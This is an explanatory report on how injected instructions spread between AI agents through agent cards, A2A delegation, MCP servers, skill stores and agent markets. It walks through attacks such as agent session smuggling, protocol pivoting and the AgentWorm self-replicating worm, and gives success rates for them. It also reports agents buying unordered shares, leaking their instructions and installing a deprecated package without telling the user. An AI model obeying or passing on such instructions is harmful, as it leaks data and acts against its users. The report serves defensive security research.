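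The spread depended mostly on whether assistants came across infected files. An assistant that read one adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read carried the goal. A laboratory test that gives the text directly to the second agent removes this limit. Infected files also persist, and in a larger simulation with 30 assistants, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Some chains of infection stalled for more than 20 steps before starting again. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant can pick up the instruction again from the next infected file it reads.

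### Tickets and public repositories

A support ticket can carry an instruction from one company to another. If the retailer's purchasing agent files a complaint with the carrier about a late delivery, the carrier's support agent has to read it. Any instruction that has got into the complaint then reaches an agent with access to the carrier's systems. That agent may also copy part of the complaint into an internal ticket, where an engineering agent with more authority reads it as a note from a colleague. Refusing tickets from strangers would not prevent this, because the retailer is a customer.

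Many more people can write to public code repositories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a public competition in attacking agents, placed its injections for coding agents where an attacker could plausibly write, such as comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. Lisichkin, in *I'll just call you*, another DEF CON 34 study, found a real case in Google's public `adk-python` repository, where outsiders' text could make Google's agents for sorting bug reports, proposed changes and discussions post comments of the outsider's choosing. A comment does little harm until another agent reads it. If that agent gives more weight to comments from the project's own bot than to those from strangers, it will give the outsider's text more weight than if the outsider had posted it directly.

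An instruction in a popular repository's README can also reach every company whose coding agent opens it, much like an edit to a shared tool description. But coding agents also write code, which other agents then read. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that used code repositories both to store an instruction and to spread it among coding assistants. In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent followed an injected instruction to collect the machine's IP address and then wrote the instruction into a new test interface. A fresh agent that ran the interface did the same, and the chain continued for all five hops the researchers tried. The agents shared only the newly written code, with no common conversation or memory. The researchers present this as proof that such a chain is possible, not as a measure of how often it would work.

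Someone can also add malicious instructions to a public document after an agent has come to rely on it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent named Ash followed a "constitution" in a document that someone other than Ash's owner could edit. That person later added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash obeyed by trying to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from a chat server because the document listed them as banned. This is the rug pull from the previous section, but it requires only permission to edit the document, not a tool or a server operator.

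## How do instructions pass between agents that message each other?

Agents that use A2A can influence each other without a shared spreadsheet, because every task they delegate carries text from one company into another company's model. The receiving agent is supposed to act on genuine requests, so an attacker only has to insert an unwanted instruction among them.

### One order, from card to quote

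Suppose the three companies' agents have never dealt with each other. The purchasing agent first fetches the supplier's agent card. Software processes some of the card, such as the address to contact, but the agent's name, description and list of skills are in ordinary language, and a model may read them to decide whether the agent suits the job. The request, task and artifact then follow as in the driving-route example, though the quoting agent may pause to ask whether the chairs should arrive assembled.

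| Text | Who writes it | Whose model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The supplier's staff | The retailer's |
| Request for a quote | The retailer's agent | The supplier's |
| Question during the task | The supplier's agent | The retailer's |
| Answer to the question | The retailer's agent | The supplier's |
| Finished quote | The supplier's agent | The retailer's |

To price the delivery, the quoting agent goes through the same steps with the carrier's booking agent. If each task includes one question, text passes between companies ten times in a single order. The quoting agent may also copy the carrier's delivery terms into its quote, in which case the retailer's model reads text from a company whose card it has never seen.

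### The agent card as an entry point

An agent card does roughly the same job in A2A as a tool description does in MCP, and it has similar weaknesses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists four attacks that work on both. An agent's owner can inject an instruction into the card's description, or change the card after other companies trust it. The owner can also imitate a well-known agent's name, or write skills and examples that lead other agents to send confidential information with their requests.

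A card can also do harm without containing any instructions, by causing a system to send work to the wrong agent. In April 2025, the security team Trustwave SpiderLabs reported that an agent could attract all of a system's requests with false claims about its capabilities on its card, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used for Both Attack* (2025).

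An agent may not need to lie in its agent card to be chosen over others. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan et al., 2026) had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose between agent cards for 106 flight-booking requests. The choices included a ticketing agent and a near-copy of it at a different address. When the copy's description was the original pasted three times, the models chose the copy 89.6% of the time on average. Given one positive and one negative description of similar length, they chose the positive one about 98% of the time, and they still chose the more positive one 84% of the time when the two were closer in tone. But they preferred shorter agent names, choosing the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time.

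These tests were small, used older models, and matter only for agents that choose their own partners. A retailer that fixes its supplier's address in advance avoids the problem. But the models preferred the longer card even though repeating a description adds no information about how well an agent does its job. An attacker who wants to talk to another company's agent could use this kind of repetition to get chosen.

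### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated what a hostile agent can do once another agent has chosen it. A user talked to a financial assistant that could read the user's investment portfolio and buy shares. The financial assistant got market news from a research assistant, which an attacker controlled. The two agents communicated over A2A in a test environment based on Google's Agent Development Kit, according to DCOD's *Agents IA en dérive* (2025).

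Unit 42 calls the attack agent session smuggling. The hostile agent receives a genuine request and eventually gives a genuine answer. Before answering, it uses the open session to send the other agent extra instructions or questions. The attack had two versions, each with a different goal.

In the first version, the research assistant extracted information from the financial assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for a briefing on the AI market, and it passed the request to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, as if it needed more background. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and their input specifications, and its earlier conversation with the user. Its log contains 17 entries between the original request and the finished briefing, all from this unwanted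 exchange.

In the second version of the attack, the research assistant sent the news summary along with what it presented as further processing requirements, which led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from the first version of the attack. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary. The researchers saw the extra steps because they used a developer's interface that displays every internal action.

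A dishonest supplier could use the same approach to ask the retailer's purchasing agent for the highest price it is allowed to pay. This would be difficult to filter out, because honest suppliers ask about budgets too. A hostile agent can also adjust each question based on the previous answer, which a planted product sheet can't do. The agent that does the work influences the agent that requested it, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

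Unit 42 states that its research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". It blames the implicit trust between agents, and expects the attack to work with any protocol in which agents can remember a conversation. The research assistant did follow A2A's rules, since the protocol lets an agent pause a task to ask for more information, which many ordinary tasks require. But A2A still affects how much damage misplaced trust can do, because it is designed to connect agents with different owners. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

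It also argues that MCP doesn't allow the attack in the same form, because MCP servers generally handle each call separately and don't usually have a language model behind them. But an attacker can put a language model behind an MCP server, and an agent that calls the server several times gives it several chances to adapt. The difference between the protocols is therefore probably one of degree.

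The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen the attack used outside its own tests. Neither outcome was contagion, because the research assistant belonged to the attacker from the start. Contagion would require an honest research assistant to read a planted instruction and then mislead the financial assistant. That seems possible, but the planted text would have to keep the honest agent misbehaving through a whole conversation, which is harder than getting it to send one bad message.

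Unit 42 mainly recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a notification on their phone. This could have stopped the share purchase but probably not the leak, because few systems would ask for approval each time one agent answers another's question. Unit 42 also suggests that the client agent compare every incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the session if the conversation strays from it. An order to buy shares clearly goes beyond a request for news, but a question about the user's investments might seem relevant. A signed agent card would confirm who ran the research assistant, but not that the assistant was trustworthy.

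### Do agents trust other agents more than people?

Unit 42 cites a study that found developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with. This may be part of why session smuggling works. But the finding is about how people build agents, so it doesn't establish that a model will obey an instruction from another agent when it would refuse it from a user or ignore it on a web page.

How much weight a model gives another agent's text may depend on which agent sent the request, because the text can arrive either as a user's message or as a tool result, which developers train models to give less weight. An A2A request has the role "user", and if the supplier's developers pass it to their model as a user's turn, the purchasing agent's words get the same priority as a human customer's. The supplier's reply may get less priority, because it can reach the purchasing agent's model as a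 tool result. In Unit 42's log, the exchanges with the research assistant appear as function calls and responses, as they would for any other tool. The model followed instructions in those responses, although it should have treated the responses only as information.

Qiao and colleagues tested how well injected instructions work when one agent delegates to another. They used Google's development kit to build a main agent that passed requests to specialized agents, all running on a small Llama 3 model. One specialized agent held a secret key and was told not to reveal it. Another could read files but was told to avoid sensitive ones. They sent their attacks to the main agent and ran each test five times.

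A single request to ignore confidentiality never produced the key, but repeating it up to 15 times did in three of five runs. Telling the main agent to make the file agent abandon its earlier instructions failed every time. A plain request for a settings file, of a kind that often contains passwords, worked in two of five runs. Adding a false assurance that the file contained nothing sensitive made the request work in all five.

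This suggests that a false assurance can be more effective than a direct order to ignore the rules. With only five runs of each test, however, the difference between the plain request and the false assurance could easily be due to chance. The model was also small and dated, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents that companies would use in 2026.

In another experiment, Qiao and colleagues put three agents in a group chat with a channel for human input. They gave one agent a secret and tried to get it to tell the others. It revealed the secret in one case, but the other two agents did not repeat it. In further tests on agents that used the same model, an attack that worked well on one was also likely to work on the others.

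Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Unit 42 showed whether models trust other agents more than people. In the group chat, the agents' software treated messages from the human channel and messages from other agents the same way, so the two could not be compared. A better test would give the same model the same instruction as a user's request, as text on a web page, and as a message from another agent. It would also vary whether the other agent was asking for work or replying to a request, because a reply may reach the model with a different priority.

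### Protocol pivoting

The quoting agent in the example reads the planted product sheet through MCP and contacts the booking agent through A2A, so an instruction can enter through one protocol and cause harm through the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls this protocol pivoting. *Protocol Pivoting*, the May 2026 preprint that introduced the term, defines it as an attack in which the attacker gains access through one protocol, exploits assumptions about trust between protocols, and gains abilities available only through another. It argues that the designers of MCP, A2A and the newer Agent Network Protocol worked independently, and that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone.

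The preprint describes three scenarios. In one, an attacker who has influenced an agent through MCP gains more powers when that agent delegates over A2A. In another, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to affect what an agent can do through MCP. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes an agent's behavior in another.

In June 2026, Mohiuddin described the attack again in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). This is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft divides the attack into four steps, which would look like this in the supply chain:

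1. The quoting agent reads the planted product sheet through an MCP server.
2. Following the instruction in it, the agent uses an MCP tool to reach one of the supplier's internal systems, such as its customer records.
3. The quoting agent delegates a task to the carrier's booking agent over A2A, and the booking agent gives the request the same trust as any other from the supplier.
4. The booking agent negotiates with an outside haulage firm in the supplier's name, and the firm sends the supplier the bill.

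Each step can look normal to the software that checks it. The product sheet came from the supplier's own folder, an authorized agent made the tool call, and the booking request came from a known customer. The haulage firm receives an order from the supplier and cannot tell that an outsider's text prompted it.

The draft's statement that the second agent "inherits the originating agent's trust" could mean two things. The supplier may have given the booking agent some of its own credentials, in which case limits on delegated authority would reduce what an attacker could do with them. Or the booking agent may accept the supplier's request for a truck as genuine. Those limits would help less here, because the quoting agent is authorized to order trucks.

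The draft reports no test of the full sequence and leaves movement between protocols as "an area for further analysis". Of the experiments covered so far, Yildirim and Kultekin's DEF CON study comes closest to one, but its instruction passed between agents through a shared channel instead of A2A delegation. The IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it, and by its own terms the draft should be cited only as work in progress. It expires on 3 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

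### The flaws that Mohiuddin disclosed

Mohiuddin has also reported real security flaws, but these are bugs in individual MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes five that were fixed by the servers' owners: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Much of this account comes from Mohiuddin himself, although Google's security advisory confirms the Google flaw and credits him with finding it.

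All five flaws were forms of server-side request forgery (SSRF), an old type of web vulnerability. An MCP server with this flaw accepts a web address, or part of one, from an agent and sends a request without properly checking where it will go. Someone who controls what the agent asks for, for example through prompt injection, can then make the server contact systems inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach.

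Google's flaw was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the server followed redirects without checking their destination. An attacker could supply a path to an address that redirected the server to an internal system. According to the entry, a malicious prompt could supply this path. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and added lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It also added a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a website's name points to a safe address during the check and a forbidden one when the server connects.

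JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked each address against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the code from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw was not in the original code. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and says JPMorgan confirmed and fixed it. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

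A flaw in a Rapid7 server, CVE-2026-97228, was much less serious, with a rating of 2.7 out of 10. Rapid7 fixed it in September 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The report presents Mohiuddin's work at these organizations as demonstrating attacks that can spread malicious instructions along a chain of agents. The public record for Google's flaw doesn't support this, since it describes a server that sends requests to the wrong place and mentions no second agent.

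An SSRF flaw could still help an attacker with the second step of protocol pivoting, in which an agent reaches an internal system through an MCP tool. Fixing the server would block that route, but it would not stop the quoting agent from sending a harmful request to the carrier, because delegation over A2A doesn't require a bug.

Mohiuddin considers the five fixes evidence for his broader argument. He predicted in May that, if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the argument "stopped being a guess" when a large cloud company, a bank and a national government all made it. The cases suggest that developers of MCP servers too often trust addresses they receive from agents. But SSRF was a common flaw long before MCP existed, and developers of programs that fetch web addresses would probably make this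 mistake with other protocols too. We also can't infer from the fixes what happens when an agent delegates over A2A.

### Is protocol pivoting just prompt injection?

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the iXBT report. He is right about the attack in Mohiuddin's draft, which begins when a model follows text it should have treated as information and would fail if the model ignored that text. The impersonation scenario in the preprint is less clear-cut because it also depends on one agent failing to check another's identity.

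The new name is useful mainly because it helps defenders know where to look. The supplier might test its two connections separately and find that its MCP servers accept calls only from authorized agents and that the carrier accepts A2A requests only from known customers. An instruction from a product sheet could still send a truck to the wrong address. To find this problem, the supplier would have to plant a harmless instruction in a test document and check whether it changed the quoting agent's requests to the carrier.

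## How do registries and agent marketplaces spread instructions?

Before the supplier's quoting agent can read a product sheet or order a truck, someone has to choose its MCP servers, its other add-ons and possibly its trading partners. People often choose from a public list, and an attacker who gets an entry onto a popular list can reach companies that have nothing to do with each other. The word "marketplace" covers three such lists:

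- A registry lists MCP servers, which supply text to a company's model and may also run code on its machines.
- A skill store distributes skills, which are packages of written instructions for an agent, often with code. Agents treat a skill's text as guidance, so the attacker doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data.
- An agent market lets buying agents find selling agents and deal with them. Nobody installs anything, but a seller's description reaches the model of every buyer whose search returns it.

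### Registries of MCP servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security tested how carefully registries check what they list by submitting a harmless stand-in for a malicious server to 11 of them. Nine accepted it, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, and the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that they did so without any review. The test does not show how many companies would install such a server. OX Security advises companies to install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry.

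A check at submission can't catch malicious changes made to a server later. In September 2025, after a series of harmless versions, the publisher of the email server postmark-mcp released an update that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. The update used ordinary malicious code, but a rug pull could have reached the same users the same way. A digital signature would not have helped, because the update came from the real publisher.

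### The dispute over local servers

OX Security's larger claim is about how MCP starts a server on the user's own machine. MCP's official software libraries run a command from the host's configuration, then exchange text with the program it starts, an arrangement called STDIO. The libraries don't check that the command starts an MCP server. The researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users enter a command to start their own server. The tool ran any command a user entered, even when no server started and it reported an error, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

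An attacker who can influence the configuration can therefore run programs on the machine. OX Security lists ten affected products and reports that it ran commands on six live platforms. In six of the ten products, the attacker enters the command through the product's own interface. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, is more relevant to contagion because text that its agent reads can cause a command to run without any action by the user. Once the command runs, an injected instruction could spread as ordinary malware.

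OX Security estimated that "up to" 200,000 server instances are vulnerable. It counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers but didn't explain in its announcement how it got from that count to the estimate.

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behavior expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain gave a similar answer. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but still left developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same problem. It wants the official libraries to run only approved commands, or only what a server declares in a published manifest.

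Anthropic is right that running a command is not a flaw in itself, since a local server is a program and something has to start it. The security vendor Penligent says the danger lies in products that let untrusted text reach the command. But Anthropic's argument about permission doesn't fit every case. The Windsurf attack needed no action from the user, and in a web product a stranger may enter the command without anyone asking the machine's owner.

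When this many developers make the same mistake, a safer default would probably prevent some of the damage. A list of approved commands would not be enough by itself. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had one, and the researchers got around it with npm and npx, standard tools for downloading and running published packages. A library could not simply forbid npx, because many legitimate MCP servers start through it.

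### Servers that agents install from memory

An agent can also install a server without consulting any registry. When a developer asks a coding agent to set up a server for GitHub, the agent may use a package name that its model learned in training. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a study by Glow Labs, a security research team, of recorded sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of these sessions, the name apparently came from the model's training data, and in the rest, the user had asked for the old package. Because the study covered only sessions involving abandoned servers, the 98% is not a share of all installations.

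The servers include reference examples from Anthropic in a repository that no longer receives security updates. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them. The worst is in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. Injected text can make the agent start any program on the machine in place of the browser, and the developer's earlier approval of web browsing covers the call. Glow Labs has not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

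Since July 2025, users and their agents have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times from npm, a public store of software packages. The number of affected machines is probably much smaller, because one machine can download the same package many times. npm's rules make the packages hard to withdraw. Owners can't withdraw a package that several people own, that other public packages depend on, or that reached 300 downloads in the previous week. The abandoned GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. npm removes packages that contain malware, but Glow Labs found no case of npm removing one for a vulnerability.

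Owners can mark a package as deprecated, which produces a warning but doesn't prevent installation. In one session, the agent looked up the package, saw the warning and installed it anyway without telling the user. According to Glow Labs, only fixes from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using these servers. Without waiting for the owners, companies can also check each command before the agent executes it.

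Glow Labs saw the same pattern in several coding agents running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The models have learned the same outdated names, so using a mix of them protects companies less against this attack than it might against others.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, often with access to their files, email and passwords. ClawHub is its official skill store. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

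Koi Security (2026) audited the whole store and found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. A typical skill promised to track a cryptocurrency wallet or summarize YouTube videos. Its documentation listed a helper program as a requirement, but the program was malware that stole passwords and wallets. The other six skills worked differently. For example, one posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's stored access keys to an outside address.

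The instruction to install the helper could work on a person or an agent. Antiy CERT describes users being tricked into copying the command and running it themselves. Unit 42, which later examined skills built the same way, describes agents carrying out the step. In both cases, each victim got the skill from the store, so the attack reached many victims without spreading from one victim's agent to another. Skills can also carry an attack between agents, and AgentWorm, an experimental self-spreading attack, uses them as one of its routes.

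Published counts of the malicious skills differ widely. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, reports only 49, while Antiy CERT reports 1,184.

| Source | What it examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, start of February 2026 | All 2,857 skills then in the store | 341 (12%) |
| Antiy CERT, to 5 February 2026 | The store's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi Security, 16 February 2026 | The store as it grew to more than 10,700 skills | 824 (about 8%) |
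| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills | 49 "likely malicious" (2%) |

Koi Security's first figure of 341 and Antiy CERT's 1,184 probably differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Koi Security counted malicious skills available in the store at the time, while Antiy CERT counted every malicious package it could identify in the store's history, including those ClawHub had already taken down. The store's growth can't explain the gap, because Koi Security's later scan covered far more skills and still found fewer than 1,184. Twelve accounts uploaded the 1,184 packages, and one of those accounts uploaded 677.

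Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes 1,184 as the number of skills released when ClawHavoc broke out, which is narrower than Antiy CERT's own description. The low count in *ClawdPwned* comes from an audit that used different criteria, based on a general list of security risks for language models. Koi Security's figure of 341 out of 2,857 is the most useful for estimating the risk to someone browsing the store in early February. Antiy CERT's number better reflects how much attackers had uploaded.

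### What ClawHub checks now

ClawHub first removed many of the skills and let users report others, automatically hiding any skill that more than two users had reported. Later in February it added two automated checks: VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and its own ClawScan. On June 1 it announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. By April there were nearly 50,000 skills for Tencent to scan, so human reviewers could hardly have read them all.

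These checks don't catch every malicious skill. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that users could still download. One used the same fake helper trick as ClawHavoc and had received a "pass". Another followed its malicious command with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. A different security company had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

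Two of the five made money by directing agents rather than by installing malware. A skill called money-radar gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It instructed the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website before answering and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could therefore change what every user's agent recommended without editing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

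The other skill, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator planned to buy the token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Agents with different owners would act together, but they took their instructions from the skill, not from each other.

Scanners also often miss harmful advice that sounds reasonable. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 skills that add guidance to OpenClaw's context when it starts. One skill described a software project's version history as disposable clutter. When the user later asked for more disk space, the agent deleted the history. The abstract reports that the attacks succeeded 16.0% to 64.2% of the time across six models and that 94% of the skills evaded existing scanners. The introduction gives success rates of up to 89% with a larger set of requests,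 so the exact range is uncertain.

Honest skills use the same start-up mechanism. Liu and colleagues found 134 popular skills on ClawHub that do, including one with 221,000 downloads. Someone who took over that publisher's account could give many agents new guidance with one update. Unit 42 recommends that companies verify who published a skill and read its source files line by line. Verifying the publisher would help against impostors, but money-radar shows why companies also need to read the files. Even careful readers of that skill would not have seen what the publisher later put on its website.

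### Sellers that plant instructions for buyers

In an agent market, the attacker can be an ordinary participant. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft Research to study how buying and selling agents behave. Each buying agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. All the customers and businesses were invented. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another.

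To test manipulation, the researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions containing false awards, fake customer reviews or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. They also tested two prompt injections. The basic one was an instruction for buying agents to always choose that business. The strong one was a fake emergency notice accusing the competitors of crimes and health violations. The researchers then compared the payments that the dishonest business and its competitors received.

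| Buying agent's model | Effect of prompt injection | Effect of false awards and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly small, but larger for the strong version with restaurants | Small |
| GPT-4o | Often redirected all payments | Increased payments to the dishonest business |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Often redirected all payments | Increased payments, with these models especially vulnerable |

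A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, made so few payments of any kind that its results are of little use for judging manipulation. Microsoft Research's summary of the same study, *Magentic Marketplace*, names Sonnet 4 as the resistant model in its text, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.5, as does the paper.

Buying agents' preference for early offers may also help dishonest sellers, even without injection. In a separate test, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest seller with a fast agent could therefore win orders before honest competitors replied. The simulated market also had no reviews or ratings to warn buyers about a seller. A signed payment mandate, which records what a user has authorized an agent to buy, could limit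 the loss but would not make the agent choose a better seller.

The strong result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies to a few attacks written by hand. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers later generated about 30,000 negotiating tactics from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects. They tested the tactics in a simpler market with one buyer and one seller, where the seller valued each coffee bean at $4. In 1,000 rounds without the tactics, GPT-5.1 agents always reached deals that benefited both sides. With the tactics, the seller sometimes accepted less than $4. Absurd claims worked, including one that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" capped the price at $2. These were lies rather than planted instructions, and the attacker was the buyer, but they suggest that a model can resist familiar attacks and still fall for strange ones.

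Bansal and colleagues did not measure whether instructions spread beyond the first buyer in Magentic Marketplace. Instructions had little opportunity to do so because customers' agents dealt only with businesses, and the agents did not learn from earlier transactions.

In a market with resellers, however, the retailer's agent might buy chairs from the supplier and copy the supplier's description into its own listing, where the next buyer's agent would read it. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending their simulation to such supply chains, where agents both buy and sell. Huang and colleagues mention a separate Microsoft test in which single malicious messages passed through more than 100 agents, but those agents belonged to a network and were not trading in this market.

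## How far and how fast could an instruction spread on its own?

An injected instruction spreads without further help from the attacker only if three conditions hold at each agent along the way. The instruction has to remain in the agent's conversation, memory or files until the agent next deals with another agent. The agent has to act on it. The agent also has to pass it on intact, including the part that makes the next agent do the same.

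How far an instruction spreads depends largely on how often agents meet all three conditions, and how fast it spreads depends on how often they contact each other. Researchers have several times measured how often agents meet the conditions, but their figures for contact rates are mostly assumptions.

### Prompt Infection

Morris II spread between email assistants. Later in 2024, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested self-replication among agents that message each other directly. The first experiment lined up agents with different jobs, such as reading documents, summarizing and editing. Text in an email, PDF or web page told the first agent to drop its job, carry out the attacker's task and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The experiment also tested an instruction that reached the second agent but didn't copy itself. When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation,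 this instruction struggled to get past the second agent, while the self-copying one could continue down the line.

The second experiment simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11. The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as fewer uninfected agents remained. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them, so the attacker's text included an instruction to give it the top rating. Without that addition, the infection died out after three turns.

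Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combined with a special character that marked text from other agents, it stopped every attack. The character alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through after the researchers adapted their text. They wrote their attacks by hand, so automatically generated ones might get past the combined defence too.

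### AgentWorm on real agent software

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, an assistant that people already use, running unmodified copies with default settings. The paper's first version was titled *ClawWorm*.

An OpenClaw agent reads a set of instruction files at the start of every session and can edit those files itself. AgentWorm gets the agent to add the attacker's text to one of them. The agent then treats that text as instructions from its owner. The text contains two instructions. The first is to carry out a harmful task, called the payload, whenever a session starts. The second is to pass on the whole text when the agent posts in a shared channel.

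The researchers tested three routes from one agent to the next:

- **Web page:** the infected agent shares a link, and the next agent copies the instruction from the page.
- **Skill:** the infected agent recommends a malicious skill, whose set-up steps add the instruction.
- **Direct message:** the infected agent writes out the instruction and asks the next agent to adopt it.

They combined each route with three payloads, one that collected information about the computer, one that wasted its resources and one that fetched further orders from the attacker. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the instruction, ran the payload after a restart and then passed the instruction on while answering an ordinary prompt.

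| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted about nine in ten skills. A skill is supposed to come with set-up steps, so a model has less reason to question them. The 82% for this route does not account for ClawHub's screening, because the researchers pre-installed the skill packages.

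Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that success did not depend on the payload at all. Across all models and routes, the three payloads succeeded in 69%, 62% and 57% of trials. With Minimax-M2.5 and the web route, the payload that wasted resources succeeded in 42% of trials, while the one that fetched further instructions succeeded in 90%.

In all 90 further trials, the saved instruction was still in the agent's file after five restarts. The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separate open-source framework, though less well. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt. After the researchers rewrote the payloads to avoid the scanner's rules, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

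None of the five models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool poisoning, success rates ranged from 0.4% to almost 50% depending on the model, so AgentWorm's 63% is unlikely to apply to agents in general.

### Agents that spread the instruction but don't run the payload

Kimi-K2.5 saved the instruction in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the payload in only 48%. When a new session started, it sometimes recognized a dangerous command and refused to run it. The half of the instruction about what to post in shared channels contained no dangerous command and stayed in force. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", after people who spread a disease without falling ill.

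An agent that passes on an instruction without following it is hard to notice, because its owner sees no damage. In the supply chain, the supplier's agent might refuse to run a suspicious program but still send the instruction to the carrier's agent, whose model is more likely to follow it.

Carriers also make an attack success rate a misleading measure of spread. AgentWorm's overall rate counts a trial as a failure if the payload didn't run, even if the agent was ready to infect others. A security team that tested only for harmful commands would miss these agents too.

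### How much is lost in copying

To see how far the instruction could travel, Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of agents, 30 for each route, for up to five hops each. They don't name the model used in this test, but it was presumably the study's default, Minimax-M2.5, which was also the model AgentWorm infected most easily.

| Route | Average chain length (maximum 5 hops) | Success rate per hop |
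|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

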